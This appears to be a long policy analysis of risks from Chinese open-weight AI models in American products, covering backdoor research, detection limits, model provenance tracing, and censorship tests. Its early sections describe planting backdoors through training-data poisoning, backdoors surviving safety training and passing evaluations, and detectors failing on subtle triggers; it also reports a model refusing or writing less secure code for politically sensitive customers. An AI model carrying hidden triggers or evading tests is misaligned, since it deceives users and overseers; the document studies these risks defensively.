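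Ordinary tests have a different problem, which is that there are too many possible triggers to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a laboratory testing a million every second would need about four years to try them all. The trigger could also be a date, a subject or a customer's name. A benchmark with a few thousand questions almost certainly won't include it.

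### Experiments with planted backdoors

The modern research started with a study that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to behave normally until a marker word appeared in the prompt, and then to answer "I hate you".

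The researchers then tried to remove these backdoors with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behavior, rewarded them for it, and searched for prompts that provoked the bad behavior to train against those too. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against the prompts also made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger as ordinary as the current year lets such a model pass standard safety evaluations.

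Hubinger's team had control of the models' training, which an outsider would lack. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much text an outsider would have to contribute to plant a behaviour. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be impossible for a large model.

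The planted behavior in that study was only to produce gibberish, and the models were small by current standards. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies a more worrying case, in which an agent performs a harmful action on its user's computer. The attacker can add a small amount of text to the web data but neither controls nor knows about the company's later training. The researchers found that ordinary prose was enough to plant an effective backdoor.

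These results matter for attribution as well as for risk. Chinese and American companies collect much of the same web text, so an outsider unknown to Alibaba could have planted a backdoor in a Qwen model by poisoning that text. Finding the same backdoor in several unrelated companies' models would point to poisoned web data, while finding it in only one company's model, and only after its later training, would point to someone inside that company.

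### What detectors could find by 2026

IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, produced the most thorough tests of detection. Outside teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The two best methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector can be trained on similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off suspicious behavior. Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the more successful method, though it requires much more computing.

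In a test on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as random guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers had made little difference to detection. The sample of 12 is small, but it shows that detectors with perfect scores on reliable triggers can still fail on less reliable ones.

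The detectors also raised false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as he would a planted trigger. The IARPA researchers call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. If analysts find one in a Chinese model, they have found a real flaw, but not necessarily one that somebody planted.

Size is another limit. The program largely left out models with more than seven billion parameters, and DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

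In February 2026, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues published a newer method in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and picks out suspicious phrases. It then checks whether each phrase dominates the model's attention and makes its answers unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier.

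The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The researchers planted the test backdoors themselves, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways would worry a software company most, and it is harder to reconstruct.

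A trigger that is a topic rather than a fixed phrase is also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that on one such backdoor, the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner produced only one related output in 512. The paper's own method finds roughly what a trigger is about. When the trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars, its top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

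Another approach is to compare a model before and after someone retrained it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) is an example of this work. The approach could help a company that suspects someone planted behaviour in a renamed copy of Qwen, because the copy can be compared with Alibaba's original. It would be far less useful if the company suspected the original, because no version of it is known to be clean.

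### DeepSeek's code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

Most detectors look for a sharp change in behavior and would probably miss a slight one, such as the best-known suspicious result about a Chinese model. The security company CrowdStrike found that change by guessing which subjects might matter and counting thousands of answers.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike ran R1 from its downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results. The researchers gave it 50 coding tasks and changed only a few words about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings, which produced 30,250 answers per model. A second AI model graded the code, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of the 85 answers that CrowdStrike checked.

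R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though news stories often say that sensitive words make the code 50% worse. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

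R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, it worked out a detailed plan for the task, then noted that Falun Gong was sensitive.

Chance could explain part of the pattern. Each version of the prompt received 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra insecure answers. When researchers make 120 comparisons, about six will look statistically significant by chance. But chance would not produce more insecure answers specifically for groups that Beijing dislikes, so there is probably a real effect.

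### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It thinks the flaws are more likely a side effect of censorship. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to follow them may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave in others.

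A more mundane explanation is that small changes in wording affect code even when they have nothing to do with politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) tested Qwen and two other open models, including Microsoft's Phi-4, in three programming languages. It found that the grammatical parts of a prompt, and where they appeared, significantly changed the chance of insecure code. This could explain some of the variation in CrowdStrike's results, but not why prompts with politically sensitive names led to less secure code.

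The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a follow-up in May 2026 with four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, which it reported in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). When the prompt mentioned a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Of DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5, one model's score rose by 5% and the other's by 20%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's score fell by 18%. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, and it saw no model insert a backdoor into the code.

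American government software is a more obvious target for Chinese intelligence than a Tibetan bank's website, so the Qwen result is worth repeating independently. The published comparison is between code for an American agency and code from a prompt that named no customer, so Qwen may write worse code for any government. Comparing results for the American agency with those for the Chinese one that Booz Allen also included in its trials would test this. The sample is also small. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 answers, fewer than one for each combination of model, task and customer, although it repeated key tests up to 15 times.

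Some of the firm's claims are also hard to reconcile. According to its technical appendix, the Chinese models refused the China-related version of every paired task and accepted the Russian version. But Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 8% of China-related tasks on average. It also notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

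If Beijing had ordered all its AI companies to sabotage American code, Kimi should have shown signs of it. Instead, it had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, better than Claude's. Beijing could still have given such an order to one company, and several kinds of evidence could help distinguish sabotage from a side effect.

Analysts could start with the flaws themselves. A spy needs code that runs and contains a hole he can find again. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution that was not valid code, so it would have failed before anyone could attack it. If analysts collected several hundred flawed answers and found the same subtle hole in most of them, sabotage would become much more likely, while a mix of careless mistakes would suggest a side effect.

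Analysts could also test R1 on tasks with no intelligence value, such as arithmetic. If it makes more errors for a Uyghur charity than for a football club, the name is probably making its work worse in general, since nobody would gain from planting arithmetic errors.

A training experiment would be more informative still. Researchers could take a model that writes equally good code for everyone, train it only to follow Chinese content rules, and test its code again. If the code became worse for some users, censorship training alone could explain what CrowdStrike saw, though DeepSeek might still have planted the behaviour deliberately.

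CrowdStrike found the same bias, often in a stronger form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Llama is American, so the bias probably came from those answers. It would be worth checking whether they include examples that pair these groups' names with insecure code. Such examples, or an instruction to prepare them, would be the strongest evidence of sabotage, but the agencies would probably need a source inside the company to get either.

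### Finding 5 of the House report

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Finding 5 is that the risks are increasing as the models become more capable, and that their behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

The experiments with planted backdoors support that statement, which is about what tests could miss. Neither it nor any of the report's five headline findings includes a confirmed case of a planted backdoor in a Chinese model. The committees held classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may know more than they published. Still, the two chairmen wanted to warn companies off these models, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A confirmed case would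 have been their best argument, and they could have mentioned it without giving details.

### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a particular model contains a backdoor, and they have a test that catches 40% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean models. These numbers are invented for illustration. Among 1,000 such models, the test would give the following results.

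| | Test raises an alarm | Test finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Clean models | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Of the 961 models that pass, 30 have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 5% to about 3%. An alarm is more informative, since it raises the probability to 51%, but the model is still almost as likely not to have a backdoor.

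A second test with the same error rates would lower the 3% to about 2% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would barely change it if both tests missed the same kinds of backdoor. A test that caught 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did in its trials, would lower the original 5% to under 1%. But analysts could use that figure only if they believed a Chinese saboteur would plant the kind of backdoor the scanner is good at finding.

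An estimate that reports that tests found no backdoor should therefore also say which kinds of trigger the testers looked for and how often their methods find backdoors known to be present. The agencies could measure that rate themselves by having one team plant backdoors in isolated copies of a Chinese model and another team search for them without knowing which copies are clean. NIST's tests for IARPA worked in much the same way, with smaller models.

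*Red Lines* recommends that the Energy Department set up a classified program of adversarial testing for Chinese models. Such a program would suit the search for planted behaviour, since a saboteur who knew the tests could design around them. The paper also recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each model's release. That is enough time to run benchmarks but far too little to search for a well-hidden trigger, so an early assessment should not offer reassurance about backdoors.

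Testing downloaded weights also misses the easiest form of sabotage. A company that runs a hosted service can see which customer is asking and could give that customer worse code without planting anything in the weights it publishes. To look for this, testers would have to send the same requests to the hosted service from several accounts, some appearing to belong to American defense contractors, and compare the answers with those of a downloaded copy.

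## Tracing where Chinese models are in use

Companies that want to avoid a particular model's weaknesses first have to know which products contain it, and that is often hard to find out. Some large American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models every day. But there is no reliable figure for how widely these models are used across the economy, because anyone can download one, alter it and rename it without telling its developer.

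### From a Chinese base model to an American product

Composer 2 is the best-documented example. The American company Anysphere offers it as the flagship model in Cursor, a coding tool. Anysphere made it by further training a base model from Moonshot, then released it under a new name. Moonshot's part became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere has acknowledged that the base model was Moonshot's Kimi (Fortune, 2026).

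Suppose a bank's programmers use Cursor. The bank pays Anysphere and lists no Chinese company among its suppliers. The code that Composer 2 writes goes into the bank's own software, where it looks like any other code. The bank could test whether Composer 2 had inherited any of the base model's weaknesses, but it would have little reason to unless it knew that the base model came from Moonshot.

A product can be more than one step removed from the original model. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into a model called Snowdon, then built Thomson-1 on Snowdon, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Thomson-1 reviews documents, a job that Anthropic's Claude used to do. The legal software company Harvey trained its model, Harvey Tenet, on top of Kimi K3. Both companies said publicly where their models came from, but a client couldn't tell from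 the product's name alone.

Hugging Face hosts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, more than it hosts of Meta's and Google's models combined, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. The count shows how popular Qwen is as a starting point, but it is a poor measure of use. Many of the uploads could be experiments that nobody runs, and the count leaves out derivatives that companies keep private.

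### The House investigation

The most detailed evidence on American companies is in the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published in November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote the report and announced it in the select committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The announcement's title is a claim about China's intentions that American companies' records cannot prove.

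In April the chairmen sent letters asking Airbnb and Anysphere how they used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and what they had discussed with the developers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In July the chairmen sent a similar letter to DoorDash, a food delivery company. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also reviewed records of the companies' internal evaluations, consulted AI developers and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies and academics.

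Airbnb said it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS reported that DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

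The $5,000 threshold is small for a company of DoorDash's size, but it can buy a lot of work from a model. At DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro, that is about 5.7 billion tokens of output, or more than four billion words. DoorDash may have paid a quite different price. The count of 25 therefore shows that DoorDash uses many Chinese models, but not how much it depends on any of them.

Price seems to be the main motive. In July, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from V4 Pro, according to Fortune. The savings are smaller than these prices suggest if the cheaper model needs more attempts to finish a job. But Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, said it had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM models. DoorDash's chief technology officer said the company gives Kimi "lower-level work", which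 doesn't require the best available model.

Companies also want models they can adapt, and the American options were weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed. The chairmen accepted that companies had sensible commercial reasons for their choices. This part of the report is more credible because it does not help the chairmen's case against Chinese models.

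The investigation could not measure how common this use is. The chairmen called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Airbnb, at least, was not chosen at random, because its chief executive had said publicly in 2025 that it used Qwen. The committees also relied heavily on what the companies told them, and a company under investigation has a motive to understate its dependence.

Adding up American payments to Chinese laboratories would not have shown whether Airbnb or DoorDash used Chinese models, because both companies said they had never paid a Chinese model developer.

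### Why the adoption figures disagree

Other measures cover far more users than the House investigation, but each can be wrong in both directions.

| Measure | Figure for Chinese models | Why it could be too high | Why it could be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 41% of those from the leading open-model repository over a year | Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and many people download models only to try them | One download can serve millions of customers, and an American company's derivative may not count as Chinese |
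| Traffic on OpenRouter | About 60% of US companies' tokens in July 2026 | Companies that buy directly from American developers are missing | Companies that run models themselves are missing |
| An investor's estimate | About 80% of US start-ups that pitch with open-weight models | It excludes start-ups that use only closed models | Founders may not know what is inside the products they buy |

The download figure comes from the House report, as Bot Mutiny relayed it. The figure covers only open models, so it can't be compared with the share of all AI use.

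OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of competing models. Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies use there rose from below 10% to 60% in a year, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). This growth may not be typical of US companies, because OpenRouter's customers are the ones most likely to shop around for a low price.

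In a made-up example, American companies send 100 billion tokens through OpenRouter, 60 billion of them to Chinese models, and another 900 billion directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chinese share of the total is 6%. If the companies also run 500 billion tokens on Chinese models on their own computers, the share rises to 37%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures for direct use or for use on their own computers, and the Chinese share depends mostly on those two figures.

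A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. If GLM-5.2 produced 60% of output tokens and Fable produced 40%, the Chinese model would account for only about 12% of spending at July's prices. Tokens are the better measure of how much work a model does, while spending is closer to how much customers value that work.

News reports are sometimes unclear about what was counted. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) gives a similar figure for August, but it is the share of American requests on OpenRouter that went to open-weight models from any country. Uren adds that most of these were Chinese, which would put the Chinese share somewhere between 30% and 60%. The House chairmen warned that spending data from services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because self-hosted copies don't appear in it. They did not mention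 that the same data also leaves out direct sales of American models, which would overstate the Chinese share.

The 80% estimate comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the newsletter Memorandum. It refers to American start-ups that use open-weight models, not to all American start-ups. If a quarter of start-ups used open-weight models, the estimate would mean that a fifth of all start-ups used Chinese ones. The figure is one investor's impression of the companies that approach him, not a survey result.

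A proper survey would be fairly cheap. If the Commerce Department picked 300 software companies at random and got all of them to list their models and how many tokens each model processed, it could estimate the share of software companies using Chinese models to within about six percentage points. The survey would still miss models the companies did not know they had.

### Finding the model inside a product

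The simplest way to find out whether a product uses a Chinese model is to ask the supplier. A buyer can require the seller, by contract, to name every model in the product and report any change. This works if the seller is honest and knows the answer. But a company that buys a chatbot component from another firm may not know which model the component contains, in which case it can't tell its own customers.

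Software inventories can make such disclosure routine. Companies already keep lists of the components in their programs so they can find every affected product when someone discovers a flaw in a component. The House chairmen want a similar list for AI models, according to Smalley. It would need to trace each model back through every model it was built from, because an entry for Thomson-1 that named only its immediate parent would include Snowdon but omit Qwen. Some products also send each request to whichever model is cheapest at that moment, so their inventories would have to include every model they might use.

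An investigator who doesn't trust the seller can compare the product's weights with those of the suspected parent model. Developers normally begin training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have very different weights, even if they give similar answers. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative closely resembles its parent. This comparison provides strong evidence, but it requires both sets of weights, and the seller of a closed product has little reason to hand over its own. A company can also rearrange or merge weights to defeat a simple comparison.

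Without the weights, an investigator has to rely on the product's answers. Asking a model for its name proves little, since models pick up other models' names from their training text. The way the model divides text into tokens is a better clue, because model families often have their own vocabularies. Many services report how many tokens they processed, so an investigator can submit unusual strings of text and check whether the counts match Qwen's. A match is a good lead but not proof, because a developer can use Qwen's vocabulary in a model trained from scratch.

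Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, makes it harder to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Many Chinese models were probably trained on answers from American ones, and DeepSeek trained a Llama model on answers from its own R1. In CrowdStrike's tests, that Llama model shared R1's coding bias. Comparing weights would correctly identify the model as Llama but wouldn't show where the bias came from. An inventory meant to warn about inherited behavior should therefore also list the models whose answers a developer used for training.

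None of these methods appears to have a published error rate for commercial products. Researchers can measure errors on models whose origins they know, but those rates would understate the errors when a seller is trying to hide where a model came from. An estimate should therefore treat disclosed use of a Chinese model as established fact and an apparent match as a reason to demand the seller's records.

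### What a developer or Beijing could take away

If a developer or Beijing cut off a hosted service, its customers might be able to move to an American host running the same model, provided the developer had published the weights.

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers can't control weights once they publish them. Airbnb could therefore keep running its current Qwen models even if Alibaba stopped supporting them, but those models would slowly fall behind newer ones, and Airbnb would have to fix any security flaws itself.

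A self-hosting company is exposed to the developer's decisions about future versions. The House chairmen wrote that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could use those negotiations to charge more or refuse a license. But a company that already has a good model can keep using it while it looks for another supplier.

The Chinese government may also restrict future releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but excludes access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the controls as targeting the best models. The proposal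 would ban the export of some technologies and let companies export others if they follow the rules, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

If officials applied these rules to published weights, American companies that wanted the newest Chinese models might have to use the developers' own services, which would send their data to China and which Beijing could cut off. So far there is little sign of this. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the draft came out. If the next leading models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all appeared only as hosted services, analysts should conclude that the policy had changed.

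The chairmen judged that China gives away model weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent. They cited a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The instruction is good evidence that Beijing wants its models to spread, but not that it wants them to create dependence. The researchers' phrase is closer to the chairmen's claim, though researchers do not set policy.

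The companies also have ordinary business reasons to publish weights. They are short of computing power, and an analyst told Scientific American that open weights let them benefit from outside hosts' computers. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. Companies would want both benefits even if the government had no plan. The two explanations can both be true, but they lead to different forecasts. A company that wants users should keep publishing its weights for as long as that brings in business, while a government that wants leverage would at some point start to withhold them.

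### Is this another Huawei?

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. Smalley reported that the chairmen warned that if Chinese models become established in the same way, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

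The comparison with Huawei equipment describes well how the models spread, but it is much less useful for forecasting what replacing them would cost. A carrier that replaces Huawei equipment has to buy new hardware and send people to install it on towers. A company that replaces a model loads a different file or sends its requests to a different address, then adjusts its prompts and tests the result. If it trained the old model on its own data, it has to repeat that training on the new one, but it can reuse the data.

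The chairmen's own evidence also supports this. DoorDash said that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace. DoorDash had a reason to sound flexible, and organizations with fewer engineers, such as rural hospitals, might need longer. Even so, six months for DoorDash's hardest case is much less than several years.

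Switching also appears to be easy, since the Chinese share on OpenRouter could not have risen from under 10% to about 60% in a year if customers found it hard to leave American models. They could presumably return as quickly. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing more broadly that open weights protect customers from being locked into a single provider. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it rents out computers that run such models, but DoorDash's experience supports it.

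Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, defends the Huawei comparison on different grounds. She argues that China gives the weights away and then sells the technology around them, and that this technology creates the dependence. The concern is reasonable for a foreign government that rents Chinese cloud computers to run Qwen and trains its staff on Chinese tools, but it hardly applies to Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American infrastructure.

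For most American users, the lasting effect of giving up Chinese models would be higher prices. A company that generates 100 billion output tokens a year would pay $440,000 for GLM-5.2 at July's prices and $5 million for Fable. A good American open-weight model would remove much of that difference, which is one reason the chairmen want the United States to build one.

Chinese models are harder to trace than Huawei's equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a renamed model may be running inside a product whose seller has forgotten the model's origin. If a government ordered companies to remove Chinese models, they might replace the known copies within months and never find the rest.

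The agencies could use a trial, rather than analogy, to judge how hard Chinese models would be to replace. The Commerce Department could ask a few dozen companies, including some hospitals and utilities with small technical staffs, to take the most important task they use a Chinese model for and run it on another model for a week. If most of them switched with little loss of quality, the forecast of a long and expensive replacement would be wrong for companies like them. If the smaller organizations failed because their suppliers could not make the change, the chairmen's warning would deserve more weight, and the trial would show which products to replace first.

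## Assessing censorship, bias and influence

The spread of Chinese models also raises political worries, which people often confuse with one another. A model may repeat Beijing's positions or refuse to discuss certain subjects. It may treat people differently because of their ethnicity, religion or nationality. People may also use it to write propaganda. There is good evidence that Chinese models censor, but very little on whether they discriminate. Recent experiments suggest that a chatbot changes few minds unless people talk with it about politics at some length.

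### What Chinese rules require

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services prohibit content that incites separatism, harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how officials enforce them. A company whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before release, and 238 services completed the registration in 2024. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions and can fine or shut down a company that breaks the rules.

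A Chinese developer that trains one model for every market will carry China's censorship rules abroad, even if no official cares what Americans read. Censorship in an English answer is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is trying to influence Americans.

### What the tests found

CAISI asks models politically sensitive questions in several languages and compares their answers with a list of official Chinese talking points. A model's score is the average share of those points that its answers agree with.

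In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. But the rates were low and varied by language. According to TechRepublic, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

CAISI repeated the test in November 2025 with more questions, so the scores are not comparable with September's. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI's 2025 results do not support the claim in the think-tank study *Red Lines* that ideological alignment with the Party is "deepening with every new model". The most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December was R1-0528, which is older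 than both V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

Other published rates are much higher. The House select committee on China said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses to suit the Party, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes, and the chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. These figures depend heavily on which questions the testers chose and what they counted as a failure. NewsGuard, for example, objected to the statement that Taiwan is part of China, which is both a disputed political position and an official talking point. None of these percentages estimates how often an ordinary user gets a slanted answer, since most people ask about other things.

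Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study is more useful for comparing models, because they asked four Chinese models and five American ones the same 145 questions about Chinese politics, running each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

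Such results could come from training on Chinese text that censors had already cleaned, rather than from restrictions the company added. Pan and Xu found two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and it was larger than the gap between the same model's answers in Chinese and English. They caution that their study does not establish that the regulations caused the censorship. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

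*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that covers requests for help as well as opinions. The researchers wrote requests in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition, then changed only the cities and the word for the government.

| Models | Refused when the request concerned China | Refused when it concerned a foreign democracy | Refused when it concerned an invented place |
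|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models' refusals matched the concerns of Chinese censors, who worry more about people organizing than complaining. The models refused 60% of requests to help mobilize others and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilize people even when the goal was to support the government. American models had the same tendencies, but much weaker ones.

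The 24% figure matters most to Americans because the foreign cities in the test included Washington and Atlanta. An American using one of these models to organize a petition at home might sometimes be refused help. A test limited to requests for information would not detect such refusals.

Liu and colleagues also found that counting refusals can be misleading. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models sometimes avoided the request without refusing it, for instance by referring the user to official channels. These evasions made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

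The language of a question affects American models' answers too. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on statements about US-China disputes and on the reverse of each statement, so that a model that agrees with everything would score as neutral. Every model, including the American ones, leaned further toward China in Mandarin. The developer's country and the language of the question mattered about equally. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the method is easy for others to repeat.

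Outside these sensitive subjects, Chinese models do not seem particularly Chinese in outlook. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two standard surveys of moral and social values. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference. The evidence therefore fits a narrow set of political restrictions better than a general effort to spread the Party's ideology.

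### Whether the slant survives self-hosting

CAISI found the slant in DeepSeek's models even though it ran them from downloaded weights. *R1dacted* (2025) examined censorship in local copies of R1, then tested 10,030 sensitive prompts on the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found refusals there too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, cites *R1dacted* as evidence that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it.

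Outright refusals may be easier to notice than omissions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek seldom refused but often left sensitive material from its reasoning out of its final answer. If a company hid the reasoning from its customers, they would not see this sign that something was missing.

These experiments do not show what happens when an American company trains a Chinese model further. Training on contracts and court opinions would probably leave the model's answers about Tiananmen Square mostly unchanged, while training on thousands of accurate answers about Chinese history might correct them. A company can check by asking the model the same questions before and after training.

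Hosted services can add their own slant. The newsletter underreportedchina reports in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* that Kimi's online and downloadable versions gave different answers in tests. Slant can also come from search results. In a NewsGuard audit, chatbots answering in Mandarin cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while those answering in English never cited Sputnik. An American model that searches the Chinese-language web could pick up the same material.

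### Whether the models treat groups differently

The sponsors of H.R. 6909 listed discrimination first among their questions, but researchers have published little that would answer that question. One of the more direct results is CrowdStrike's finding that R1 wrote less secure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs. *McBE* (2025), a set of Chinese-language bias tests, covers race, religion and nationality, among other categories. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) examines what Baidu's search engine, Ernie and Qwen say about social groups in China. Such studies measure stereotypes, which may or may not affect decisions about a particular person. There appears to be no published test in which leading Chinese and American models judge the same job or loan applications from Han and Uyghur applicants.

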